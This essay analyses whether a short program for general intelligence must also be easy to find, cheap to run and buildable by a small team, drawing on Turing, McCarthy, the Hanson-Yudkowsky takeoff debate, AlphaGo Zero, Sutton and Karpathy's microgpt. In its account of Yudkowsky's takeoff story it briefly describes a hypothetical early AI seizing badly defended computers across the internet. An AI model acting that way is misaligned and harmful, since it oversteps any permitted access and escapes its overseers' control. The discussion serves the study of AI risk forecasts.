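# Why a short program for general intelligence need not be easy to find, cheap to run or the work of a small team

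## Four separate claims about a program for general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system able to learn and do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Since the 1950s, writers on AI have suggested that the program behind such a system may turn out to be short. Many of them then added that people could find it quickly, run it on little hardware or build it with a handful of colleagues, and they often gave no separate argument for the additions. That makes four claims:

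1. The learning algorithm behind general intelligence has a short description.
2. That algorithm is easy to find.
3. Running it needs little computation.
4. A small team could build it.

Forecasts of a sudden local takeoff, in which one small project's AI quickly goes from weak to far beyond human ability ahead of everyone else, depend on the claims that a program for general intelligence is easy to find, takes little computing power to run and can be built by a small team. The arguments given for these forecasts often support only the claim that the program is short.

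Cooking recipes show that any one of the four claims can be false while the other three are true. The recipe for an aged cheese fits on a card: milk, rennet, salt, a cool cellar and a year's wait. A household with the card can make the cheese cheaply and without help. But someone without it has to wait a year for the result of each attempt and cannot tell from a bad cheese whether the salt, the milk or the cellar was at fault, so finding the recipe could take generations. Anyone who has watched a rock pool dry up can guess how to make sea salt, and one person with a pot can do it, but each kilogram takes nearly thirty litres of sea water and the fuel to boil it away. Serving five thousand fresh omelettes in the same minute takes a great many cooks, even though the method is one line long, obvious and cheap per plate. A book of five hundred sandwich fillings is long, but a teenager could compile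 it alone in a week and make any of the fillings cheaply.

So a recipe can meet any three of the conditions and fail the fourth. The same is true of programs, but it takes more care to say what is short, what finding it requires, and what it means to run or build one.

### The algorithm and the model

A program is a set of written instructions that a computer carries out. In ordinary software, people write all the instructions. Developers of modern AI write something smaller, a learning algorithm, which is the code that turns data into a trained model. The learning algorithm includes an architecture, which fixes the layout of the computation, and an objective, which is a score such as how badly the model predicts the next word of a text. It also includes an optimizer, which is the rule for adjusting the model to improve the score, and a training loop, which feeds in data and applies the optimizer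 repeatedly. The trained model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights.

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes a result to the next layer. The transformer, a neural-network design from 2017, underlies today's large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can then write text and code. The core of a transformer's code fits on a few pages, but a large model has many billions of weights, and no person chose any of them.

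A model's weights are also a program, in the sense that they determine what the model does with an input, but hardly anyone expects them to be short. People who call AGI a short program therefore almost always mean the learning algorithm.

### What counts as short

Description length is the size, in bits or in lines of code, of the shortest text that fully specifies a program. The formal version is Kolmogorov complexity: the length of the shortest program, in a language chosen beforehand, that outputs the object in question. The choice of language makes a limited difference. If K_L(x) stands for the complexity of an object x in language L, then for any other general-purpose language M

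K_L(x) ≤ K_M(x) + c,

where c is the length of an interpreter for M written in L, and is the same for every x. For a very long object the constant hardly matters. For an algorithm of a few hundred lines it can exceed the algorithm.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives an extreme example of this dependence. If the language is the command line of a computer with web access, a short program can download a Python interpreter, open-source code and datasets, adapt them with a small script, and produce a state-of-the-art predictor. By this measure, the best models already have short descriptions, because the web holds nearly everything needed to build them. This way of counting suits the paper's purpose, which is to determine which predictors a person or process can actually reach from a given starting point. But a claim that a program is short means little without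 a list of the resources that don't count toward its length.

The usual convention counts the code of the learning algorithm but not the programming language, the numerical libraries or the training data. The largest omission is the data. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) defines an algorithm A as an "f-succinct" description of a program P if size(A) ≤ f(size(P)), where the function f sets how much compression is required. With f(n) = n/100, for instance, a program of ten thousand lines needs an algorithm of at most a hundred lines. If such an A exists, together with a fixed procedure for turning A into P, then P has low Kolmogorov complexity. Training is not such a procedure, because it needs a vast amount of data as well as a few pages of code to produce billions of weights. The weights may therefore have no short description even if the learning algorithm is short.

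A program's length also differs from the number of ideas behind its design. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the risks of AI, held that perhaps ten insights separated the AI of the time from human-level AI. The 2023 essay *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which scores his predictions against those of the economist Robin Hanson, doubts that "few insights" amounts to "simple architecture". A few insights let engineers steer rockets, but rockets are still complicated machines.

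### Finding by thought and finding by experiment

Search effort is the labour, computing and time that people spend before they find the right algorithm and recognise it as right. Some searches consist mainly of thinking. A mathematician may spend many hours looking for a proof, and the length of the finished proof does not limit how many.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that a fairly simple core of intelligence still awaits discovery. One objection is that somebody would have found it by now. He answers that many proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a great deal of work, and that some profitable inventions, such as wheels on suitcases, could have come many years earlier. He is defending the existence of a short algorithm that nobody has found, but his examples also weaken any claim that such an algorithm is easy to find, since they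 show capable people overlooking simple things for a long time.

Other searches depend on experiment. Researchers who cannot work out in advance which version of a neural network will learn best train several and compare them, so the cost of finding a good one includes the computing for every version that failed. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final training run, the one that produced a released model, took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on computing in 2024. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that had disclosed their accounts before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The rest paid for experiments at various scales and models that the companies never released, but also for generating artificial training data, so not all of it counts as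 search. Experiments also keep chips less busy than final runs do, so the gap between final runs and the rest is probably smaller in arithmetic performed than in spending.

If thought is enough to find a short program, one gifted person might do it. But if only experiments at scale can separate a good idea from a bad one, the shortness of the winning idea does not reduce the number of trials needed. A result that is cheap to copy may still have been expensive to discover. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works from the leaders could repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost, though their three companies give mixed evidence of this: MiniMax's higher share fits the prediction and Z.ai's does not.

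### Running as training and running as inference

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as a multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. The first measures the size of a job and the second the speed of a machine, and people who discuss AI often confuse them. Denain and Wu use a formula that connects the two to money:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s of the chip × share of the peak achieved × 3,600) × price of the chip per hour.

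A job of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 11 million chip-hours on chips running at a quarter of their peak speed, if that peak is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a figure used for a chip common among Chinese developers. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the job would cost about $22 million. Ten thousand chips would finish it in roughly 47 days, while a single chip would need some 1,300 years. None of these numbers depends on the length of the code, because a three-line loop can perform ten operations or 10²⁵.

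"Running the algorithm" can mean training a model or using it, and these are jobs of very different size. Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce a trained model. Inference compute is the FLOP the finished model uses each time it answers a question or takes an action. Evidence about one is weak evidence about the other. In the comments on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a commenter argued that the essay had been too hard on Yudkowsky's belief in cheap hardware, because a laptop could already run a state-of-the-art language model once a large computer had trained it. The essayist replied that the model that fitted on a laptop was much worse than the largest ones, and that a machine that can run a model but not train it lacks a large part of intelligence, the ability to learn over the long term. Both had a point, but the commenter was talking about inference and the essayist mainly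 about training.

The commenter also described training as a way of finding the right algorithm, with the weights counted as part of that algorithm. That usage is defensible, but it classes training, the largest expense, as finding the algorithm rather than running it. Here, "finding" refers only to the learning algorithm, and training counts as running it.

Inference can require a lot of computation in total even when each answer requires little. According to press reports collected by the research institute Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. Whether inference "needs little computation" therefore depends on whether the claim is about a single copy of the model or a service with millions of users. For a forecast of takeoff, the single copy may matter most at first, and later the number of copies a project can afford to run.

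The best evidence on how much compute training needs comes from scaling laws, which are measured rules that give a model's error as a function of its size, its data and its training compute. Researchers establish a scaling law by training many models of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results. The curve applies only to the algorithm they tested. Byrnes notes that the transformer has a different curve from the LSTM, the neural-network design that led language modelling before it. He expects a future algorithm to have another curve, so different that one gaming graphics card would suffice for training as well as for inference. Scaling laws can therefore refute the claim that training takes little compute for the transformer, but not for an algorithm that nobody has written yet.

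### A team that invents and a team that builds

A "small team" can mean that few people thought of the design or that few people turned it into a working system. A short author list on an important paper is evidence of the first. Judging the second requires counting the people who collect and clean the data, keep thousands of chips running and find out why the model fails. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* cites the paper on PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023, which credited 18 authors with work on data, more than on architecture and fewer than on infrastructure.

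Any such count also needs a starting point. Byrnes expects very little work to separate a new kind of AI that has begun to look impressive from one far beyond human ability, but he also expects that reaching the impressive stage will take a lot of work, which his estimate leaves out. A count can also leave out work done earlier by other people. Two people who download a programming language, a library for neural networks and a cleaned dataset are a small team only because thousands of others have already done part of the work, much as the short command-line program is short only because the web exists.

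### What evidence would bear on each claim

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm is short | A complete, working learning algorithm in little code, or an upper limit on its length | Systems that work only with a great many separate parts, none of which engineers can remove |
| Easy to find, by thought | People derive it from principles soon after they pose the problem | Long periods in which able people have the ingredients and miss the combination |
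| Easy to find, by experiment | Small, cheap tests pick out the winner | Ideas whose advantage appears only in large runs; heavy spending on failed trials |
| Cheap to run, in training | A scaling law that reaches human-level ability on a few chips | A scaling law under which each further gain takes a much larger run |
| Cheap to run, in inference | A model of the first rank that answers on a home computer | The strongest models need a data centre for each copy, or long computation for each answer |
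| A small team invents it | Few people behind the decisive ideas, with little help from earlier work | Many necessary contributions from many groups |
| A small team builds it | A leading system from a small staff and budget | Large staffs for data, hardware and testing at every leading developer |

*Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning* (2015) argues from the size of the human genome that the algorithm for general intelligence is simple compared to modern software. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs of 2 bits each, or about 715 megabytes. Only a small proportion (the paper guesses 10%) of the part that produces genes seems to have anything to do with intelligence, and the design of the brain must fit inside that.

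This argument does support the top row, and Byrnes uses a version of it. One can object that a genome works only inside a living cell, which reads it and supplies much of the machinery, so the 715 megabytes leave out something comparable to the interpreter in the formula above. Even setting that objection aside, the genome's size limits only the length of the program. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years of trials to produce the human brain, and that size does not measure how much computation an adult brain performs or how many engineers it would take to reproduce one. Byrnes bases his estimate of a single graphics card on separate views about what the brain computes and how.

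## How earlier writers joined the claims or kept them apart

### Turing's child machine and McCarthy's fast computers

Alan Turing, the mathematician who worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer, also began from the size of a program, but he used it to estimate labour. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, guessed that a machine able to pass for a person in typed conversation would need about 10⁹ binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day himself. Sixty people working at his pace for fifty years would produce

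60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits,

which is only just enough, and only if they never threw anything away. Speed did not trouble him, since he thought the computers of 1950 probably ran fast enough already. His first plan therefore had a long program that was cheap to run, and nearly all of the cost was wages.

Turing wanted a quicker method than having sixty workers write the program for an adult mind, so he proposed to program the mind of a child and then educate it. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that so little mechanism would be easy to program. He assumed that the teaching would take about as much work as teaching a human child. KubeDojo's *The Imitation Game*, a history of Turing's paper, rightly presents the child machine as a way to do without the sixty workers. But "easy to program" here means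 easy to write down once somebody knows what to write, and Turing did not expect anyone to know this at the first attempt. An experimenter would have to build a child machine, teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. He likened this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection, and hoped it would go faster.

If the experimenter needs N attempts and each education takes effort E, then finding the right child machine takes about N × E, however short its program is. Turing roughly estimated E but not N. He hoped the program was short, and he expected finding it to take repeated trials, but he did not say how many people would run them.

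John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, made a bolder claim about speed in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), a set of questions and answers for lay readers. He reported that some people think AI needs much faster computers as well as new ideas, but he thought the computers of thirty years earlier (about 1977, counting from the 2007 revision) were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". He offered no calculation, and he warned at the start that other researchers did not share all of his opinions. He also wrote that AI programs already have plenty of speed and memory, and that what they can do depends on which mechanisms of thought their designers understand.

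McCarthy asserted that running the right program needs little computing, and with "if only" he conceded that nobody had found it. He did not claim that it was short or that a few people could write it. He also seems to have had in mind a program that people write by hand, as Turing's sixty workers would have done, and such a program needs no training run. A 1977 computer that could run a finished intelligent program might still have been far too slow to produce one from data.

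### The brain in the basement

The longest argument about whether the claims belong together was between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson. It began on a shared blog in late 2008 and included a 2011 debate at Jane Street, a trading firm. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchanges. On page 436, Yudkowsky describes the event he expects as "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he says he stole. In his scenario, a team much like the small AGI projects of the day finds deep new insights, combines them with other scientists' published work, and writes an AI in its basement that can reprogram itself.

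All four claims are in that picture, but Yudkowsky supported some of them far better than others.

He argued most carefully that the program could be short. On page 444 he gives his own version of the genome argument, in which at least nine tenths of human DNA is junk, so at most 75 megabytes are left to describe the whole body. He concludes that the brain is a less complicated artifact than Windows Vista. One page earlier he describes evolution itself as a single simple algorithm, and a very slow one. If two parents have sixteen children and two survive to breed, selection has supplied log₂(16 ÷ 2) = 3 bits of information. He cites one calculation that allows about one bit per generation. At that rate, 75 megabytes, or 600 million bits, would take some 600 million generations. This figure is rough, since another calculation he mentions allows a faster pace. Still, in his own example a very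 short procedure took billions of years to find another fairly short program.

His estimate that about ten insights were missing, on page 445, rests on much less. He considered an encyclopedia of cognitive science and a book by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Taking Pearl's account of causality as the size of one insight, he judged that the field needed about ten more of that size, certainly more than one, certainly fewer than a thousand and probably fewer than a hundred. He admitted that this was one of his more intuitive arguments. The estimate is also very weak evidence about how easy the insights would be to find. Ten more results of Pearl's rank would take a long programme of research, and the estimate doesn't indicate how anyone would get them.

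*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gives a lower number, citing page 450 for Yudkowsky's suggestion that "one or two" important insights might still be missing. On that page, however, he is counting the advantages a winner needs over its rivals. Hanson had said that a program in a basement could beat the whole world only if its design had a great many powerful advantages. Yudkowsky replied that one or two might be enough, and pointed to humans, who had outcompeted everything else that evolution produced. A winner might need only one or two advantages even if the science of AI still lacked ten insights, or fifty.

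Yudkowsky called his claim about hardware a very rough eyeball estimate with no real numbers behind it. He made it on pages 256 and 257, in a comment on a post by Hanson about manufacturing. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted that the supercomputers of 2008 would match the human brain. Yudkowsky suspected that Moravec had overestimated the computing power needed, and that one could build a mind roughly as formidable as a human one on a desktop computer of 2008, or even of 1996. He reasoned that evolution had not designed the brain very cleverly, and that neurons firing only about a hundred times a second must force it to use wasteful methods. He added that a superintelligence could design such a mind to run on something substantially smaller.

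If the hardware a mind needs depends on who designs it, the estimate describes a very good program, and people may well find worse ones first. This fits Yudkowsky's own story of a takeoff on page 261, in which an early AI runs on a cluster of a thousand processors and improves so slowly that its next round of changes would take fifty years, until it seizes badly defended computers across the internet. On page 347 he grants that people could eventually get AI with no understanding of it by simulating evolution, perhaps on a computer the size of the Moon. In his view insight and computing could largely replace each other, so the 1996 desktop would be enough only for a designer with a great deal of insight.

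### Where Yudkowsky kept the questions apart

Yudkowsky had drawn the distinction between these claims himself. In December 2008 he argued that researchers should try to understand intelligence instead of hoping that it would emerge from enough computing or enough facts. Hanson commented that anyone relying on future insights must ask how often such insights arrive and how many the job needs, and that the record so far was not encouraging (page 351). Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist is a very different question from whether people will obtain them in reasonable time, and with how large a group, and that one should take the questions separately and in order. At Jane Street he again separated whether a far better mind is possible from who develops it and in what order (page 454), and two pages later he complained that Hanson slides between the two questions.

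He thought that the program would be short and that a small team could build it, and he knew that these were separate claims. He argued by analogy that one project would pull ahead. Humans had left the chimpanzees behind after a few million years in which the brain can have changed only a little, and he expected one project to cross a threshold in much the same way. On page 441 he compared AI projects to species that cannot exchange genes, because in 2008 they mostly wrote their own code and shared little of what their systems had learned. He listed his positions from page 402 onward and said that he was giving them without justification.

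In the same list, he said that the AI he wanted, whose goals would provably stay good while it rewrote itself, would be technically difficult to build and take an extraordinary effort. By default, he expected researchers with shallow insights to build a different kind by accident. Shallow insights might therefore be enough for the accidental AI but not for the one he wanted, so the link between the ten insights and the basement is less simple than the picture on page 436 suggests.

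### Hanson's thousands of small insights

Hanson based his case on the history of other tools. Douglas Engelbart, an American computer pioneer, saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computers, and by 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience. He had the main ideas before almost anyone else, a skilled team, and a plan to use each tool to improve the next. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson says on page 10 that the trouble was not a lack of a few key insights, and he doubts that traveling through time to see modern software would have made much difference. Besides key insights, most tools need thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users.

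If that is true of AI, even a team with the correct short algorithm on paper would struggle to turn it into a working system. But the example comes from office software, and the two men disagreed about whether AI resembles office software.

He also puts numbers on the basement scenario. On page 355 he supposes twenty deep insights, each of which doubles the system's power and so gives the project just enough help to find the next. Together they multiply its power by 2²⁰, or about a million, which he says is nowhere near enough. On page 401 he reasons that the world contains about 10¹⁰ people, so a system that can beat the world must be about that many times as capable as one person. Since log₂(10¹⁰) ≈ 33, a system that starts level with one human would need about 33 doublings, and he expects it to start far lower.

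Yudkowsky did not accept that insights had to supply the whole factor. He claimed a thousandfold gain from removing the waste in human thinking, such as pursuing red herrings and clinging to silly ideas (page 400). At Jane Street he held up a laptop and observed that it runs at about two billion cycles a second, against perhaps two hundred for a brain (page 451). Even if the right program made it only a million times as fast as a person, it would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. Hanson replied that everyone else has laptops too. Fast hardware might make the whole economy grow faster, but it gives a team in a basement an advantage only if its software is much better than everyone else's.

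Hanson was too sceptical that the program could be short. On page 341 he calls it "pure fantasy" that one could get human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture, and large language models have come much closer to that than he expected. Their short learning algorithm counts in favour of Yudkowsky. But it needs an enormous amount of human writing, which counts in favour of Hanson, who says on the next page that an AI will have to inherit large parts of the accumulated content of human culture.

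Hanson allowed one case in which a small project might leap ahead, where engineers learn to scan a human brain and run a copy of it as software. A copy that is almost right does nothing useful, but one that is fully right works as well as a person. If computing is cheap when the first copy works, its owners can run a great many copies very fast. If computing is still expensive, which Hanson thought more likely, they get a few slow copies and no great advantage (pp. 461–463). His reasoning applies just as well to a suddenly discovered learning algorithm, since the discoverer's lead depends on how much the algorithm costs to run.

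### Scoring the debate

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn checked the book's testable predictions against later events. 1a3orn concluded that Hanson had done slightly better, though a reader who weighted the topics differently could call it even. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc, a vast database of hand-entered facts that Hanson admired, would lead nowhere. Hanson was right that AI projects would settle on similar designs and benefit from each other's improvements.

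1a3orn thought Yudkowsky was plainly wrong to write that returns on better algorithms would outweigh returns on hardware. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet drew attention by training on graphics chips. From then until 2020, the computing used in training runs doubled about every six months, and nearly every advance relied on this growth. But on page 628 Yudkowsky says he cannot rule out that a large agency would develop AI on huge amounts of hardware from the start.

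1a3orn declined to score Yudkowsky on whether a general AI would have a simple design. Yudkowsky had recalled telling Hanson that people design cars without a part of the brain for car design, and that this hinted at simple, general systems. 1a3orn searched the book for "car" and "cortex" and could not find the argument. The book does contain a prediction that an AI able to do biology research as a person does would also be able to learn many other jobs. A broad system could have a long or a short program, and so could a system that rests on a few insights.

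Several readers objected in the comments, and some of them separated the claims better than the debaters had. One commenter thought Yudkowsky was clearly ahead on very general architectures and on how soon AI would arrive, and Hanson on computing, capital investment and the need for large projects. On this view, events have supported the claim that the program is short and counted against the claims that it is cheap to run and that a small team can build it.

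Another commenter thought that GPT-4, OpenAI's model of that year, only looked like a hundred small improvements, because the first system to reach a new level often contains many hacks that later versions drop. The commenter expected somebody to match GPT-4 within two or three years with very simple code, separated from GPT-3 by no more than two real insights. 1a3orn replied that the dispute mixed several questions, among them whether progress comes in small steps, whether many people contribute to it, and whether the final design is elegant. Even if the commenter was right, the search for that simple code could take a lot of work. If engineers add a hundred tricks and later learn that only two were needed, the finished program is short, but they had to work on the other ninety-eight to find out which two mattered.

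Another exchange was about whether a lack of computing or a lack of ideas had held AI back. One reader argued that people in 2008 would have got much further with the 2017 transformer paper than with a shipment of modern chips, because they would not have known what to do with the chips. 1a3orn asked for an important system that had worked without large amounts of computing, and cited two figures. Between 2012 and 2020, better algorithms cut the computing needed for one standard image-recognition task by a factor of 44, while the computing per training run grew more than 10,000-fold. Together these give a gain of at least 440,000-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithms supplied less than a third of it (log₁₀ 44 ÷ log₁₀ 440,000 ≈ 1.6 ÷ 5.6). Another commenter thought even that share too high, because the factor of 44 comes from a single task. The first reader may still be right about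 2008, since a missing idea can hold a field back completely however much hardware it has. But the thought experiment is about the value of an idea once somebody has it, and the researchers of 2008 would have had to find it.

### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 Yudkowsky reopened the debate in response to AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, he counted its success as evidence for his side.

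The essay opens with the simplicity of the design. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had one network to propose moves and another to judge positions, while AlphaGo Zero had a single network. It discarded everything people had learned about Go over centuries and played better for it. Yudkowsky next considers whether one laboratory can get far ahead. He says that on Hanson's view it should not, because an AI for any field needs components from many suppliers, but AlphaGo Zero needed no such market. He then turns to speed. In two years, computer Go had gone from no real chance against professionals to a level so far above them that DeepMind had stopped bothering with human opponents.

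Each step adds a different claim, and evidence that a design is simple is not evidence of a laboratory's lead. The essay gives two possible reasons why nobody else could quickly build an AlphaGo Zero. Google had its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), specialised AI chips that other companies generally could not get, and DeepMind was unusually skilled at using ideas that others had already published. Both reasons suggest that the simple design was not enough, because a lead that comes from scarce chips is evidence that the program was expensive to run, and a lead that comes from skill is evidence that building it took more than knowing the design.

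The figures on hardware need the same care. The essay begins by saying that AlphaGo Zero uses four TPUs and reached a superhuman level after three days of self-play, and a reader could easily conclude that four chips did the training. According to DeepMind's paper on the program, the four TPUs were in the machine that played its matches. In the three-day training run the program played 4.9 million games against itself, at about 0.4 seconds a move. With roughly 200 moves to a game, that comes to

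4.9 × 10⁶ × 200 × 0.4 s ≈ 3.9 × 10⁸ seconds,

or more than twelve years of play. To fit it into three days, DeepMind had to keep about 1,500 games going at once. So the finished player was cheap to run, and training it took far more hardware, although the learning algorithm was simple by the standards of the field.

Hanson replied that computer science has long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting straight lines to data with linear regression. He counted AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool and said he had never claimed there would be no more. He thought people solve most practical problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, so the main difficulty is managing the complexity. For better evidence, he suggested looking at how complex the broadest and strongest available systems are.

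His test was a good one, and language models now make it possible to apply. They are much broader than any Go program, and their core design is still simple, which favours Yudkowsky. But Hanson was right on his more cautious point that success at one game, with fixed rules and unlimited practice, could not show what a system for the whole economy would need. Yudkowsky had granted that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI, and he claimed only that the result was evidence for his view.

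### One last insight, many parts, or more computing

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how an AI could improve suddenly even if the key idea was hard to find. Suppose that one insight eludes programmers for a long time while they work out everything else. When somebody finally has the idea, an AI might jump from below human level to far above it. The missing piece may be tiny, but a longer search for it makes the jump larger, because computers keep getting faster and cheaper in the meantime.

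Bostrom put this forward as a possibility. It requires that the rest of the system already works, so that one idea completes it, and that the available hardware is more than enough to run the result. If the new idea needs a year of training on more chips than anyone owns, other people have time to notice and catch up. Even under Bostrom's conditions, the idea could come to a lone programmer or to a laboratory with thousands of staff, and the laboratory is more likely to own the hardware.

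Yudkowsky had also argued against the idea that intelligence has a simple essence, though the basement scenario alone would not suggest this. In "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", a chapter published in 2007, he criticised AI researchers for "physics envy", their search for one simple process that would explain all of intelligence. He described a mind as a system of many specialised parts that depend on one another. At Jane Street he still thought that several insights were needed, and said that the number was definitely not one.

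Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards, joined the claims differently. His short essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) reviews seventy years of AI research. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs. This helped only for a while, and simpler, more general methods overtook those programs by using much more computing. Sutton argued that search and learning are the two methods that keep improving as computing power grows, and that computing keeps getting cheaper. He thought the contents of minds were hopelessly complex, so researchers should build in only the methods that can discover those contents.

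Sutton argues that simple methods win because they can use a great deal of computing, which is nearly the opposite of McCarthy's view that old computers were fast enough. His account also suggests that such methods are not always easy to find, since able researchers kept resisting the simple approach after it had won elsewhere. But he is reasoning from a handful of well-known successes, which do not rule out a simple method that needs little computing. Byrnes and the programmer John Carmack still expect one, and Yudkowsky has since attributed the huge training runs to the researchers' limitations.

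None of these authors argues for all four claims. The table gives each author's position, marked "argued" where the author gives a reason for it and "asserted" where the author only states it.

| | Short | Easy to find | Cheap to run | Small team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, child machine | Hoped for | Denied: many trials | Asserted | Not discussed |
| McCarthy | Not discussed | Implied to be false | Asserted | Not discussed |
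| Hanson and Yudkowsky: Yudkowsky | Argued, from the genome | Only implied, by the basement scenario | Asserted, as a rough guess | Argued, by analogy with humans and chimpanzees |
| Hanson and Yudkowsky: Hanson | Denied, with argument | Denied, with argument | Doubted | Denied, from the history of tools |
| Yudkowsky on AlphaGo Zero | Argued, for Go | Implied, by the speed of progress | Implied, by the four TPUs | Argued, from one laboratory's lead |
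| Bostrom, missing insight | Implied, for the last piece | Denied | Supposed | Left open |
| Sutton | Argued, for the methods | Implied to be false | Denied, with argument | Not discussed |

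## How short the transformer's learning algorithm is

Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about the length of a program that nobody had written, but the transformer's learning algorithm has been written, and anyone can count its lines. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a single Python file that trains a small GPT, the kind of transformer behind ChatGPT, and then generates text with it. At the top he wrote, "This file is the complete algorithm. Everything else is just efficiency." *microgpt*, his guide to the file, gives its length as 200 lines, which with comments come to nine or ten kilobytes, or fewer than 100,000 bits. The file uses no library for neural networks or numerical work.

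### What the 200 lines do

The program first downloads its data, a list of 32,033 first names. A tokenizer then turns the text into integers. It gives each letter of the alphabet a number and adds a 27th symbol to mark where a name begins and ends. The model predicts the next symbol from the symbols so far.

The model starts as 4,192 random weights. For each letter, the program looks up sixteen numbers that stand for the letter and sixteen that stand for its position, and adds the two lists together. The attention step multiplies the result by three tables of weights to get a query q, a key k and a value v. It then scores the current position against itself and every earlier position t:

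score(t) = q · k(t) ÷ √d,

where d is the length of the lists. A function known as softmax turns the scores into positive fractions that add up to 1, and the output of the step is the average of the values v(t), weighted by those fractions. Four such "heads" run side by side, each with lists of length four. Attention is the only place where information passes from one position to another. The feed-forward step then works on each position separately: it expands the sixteen numbers to 64, sets the negative ones to zero and shrinks the list back to sixteen. After both steps the program adds the input back to the output, which makes deep networks easier to train. A last table of weights produces 27 scores, and softmax turns them into a probability for each possible next symbol.

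The objective, or loss, is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the symbol that actually came next. To reduce the loss, the program must calculate how a small change in each weight would affect it. Automatic differentiation does this in about forty lines of code. It records each addition and multiplication with its local derivative, then works backwards from the loss, multiplying the derivatives along each path. Karpathy's example is L = a × b + a, with a = 2 and b = 3. The derivative with respect to a is b + 1 = 4, so raising a by 0.001 raises L by 0.004.

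The optimizer, Adam, uses these derivatives to adjust the weights. For each weight it keeps a running average m of the derivative and a running average s of its square, and then sets

w ← w − η × m ÷ (√s + ε),

where η is the step size and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. (A small correction to m and s matters only early in the run.) A weight whose derivative keeps the same sign moves by nearly a full step, and one whose derivative keeps changing sign hardly moves.

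The training loop repeats all this 1,000 times, with one name each time, and takes about a minute on Karpathy's laptop. The loss falls from about 3.3, which is log 27 and corresponds to guessing evenly among the 27 symbols, to about 2.37. Since e^2.37 ≈ 11, the trained model's predictions are about as uncertain as an even guess among 11 symbols. To generate a name, the program starts from the boundary symbol, draws a letter according to the model's probabilities, feeds it back in, and repeats until it draws the boundary symbol again. The results include "kamon", "karai" and "vialan".

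Two hundred lines is only an upper limit on the algorithm's description length. Analytics Vidhya's *How Andrej Karpathy Built a Working Transformer in 243 Lines of Code* (2026) describes a longer first version. *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026) traces the revisions and explains one way they shortened the file without changing the mathematics. At first, every arithmetic operation had its own function for passing derivatives backwards. In the final version, each operation stores its derivatives as plain numbers, and one short loop handles them all. One reader has since posted a GPT-style variant in 117 lines, with some design changes.

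### What the 200 lines leave out

One way to test "just efficiency" is to ask what would still be missing if Karpathy's file ran on an infinitely fast computer.

| Left out of the file | Effect on the description |
|---|---|
| The Python interpreter and basic arithmetic | Adds a constant, the same for every Python program |
| Code for graphics chips and for training across thousands of chips | Speed only, apart from rounding |
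| Software for serving many users at once | Speed only, apart from rounding |
| Newer design details, such as other ways of encoding position | Adds a few lines each |
| Hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training | Adds a few numbers |
| Changes that keep very large runs stable | Adds a few lines each |
| Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant | Adds some code and a lot of data |
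| Data selection | Adds rules or a trained filter, and the data itself |

Karpathy is right about the hardware. One reader replaced the automatic differentiation with formulas derived by hand, used a standard numerical library, and reported that the program ran about 250 times faster. The reader also reported that its derivatives passed a numerical check to about one part in a billion. The algorithm needs little of the code in numerical libraries. *A ChatGPT clone, in 3000 bytes of C, backed by GPT-2* (Carlini, 2023) presents a program that runs GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, without any such library. Its matrix routines take about 700 bytes and the transformer itself about 600. The program can only run the model, not train it, and it loads the weights from a separate file.

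Hyperparameters are different, because poor choices produce a worse model however fast the code runs. They still add almost nothing to the length of the algorithm. Karpathy's file sets the step size to 0.01 and the two averaging rates to 0.85 and 0.99, which takes about a dozen characters. The right values depend on the size of the model, the batch size and the data, and he says mistakes at scale can waste millions of dollars.

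"Just efficiency" is also too strong for the changes that keep large runs stable. As models grow, the derivatives can explode or vanish, and a faster computer does not fix that. Without these changes, Karpathy's file would probably not train a large model well, even with much larger settings. His guide describes the additions more carefully than the slogan does, as leaving the core algorithm alone but making it work at scale.

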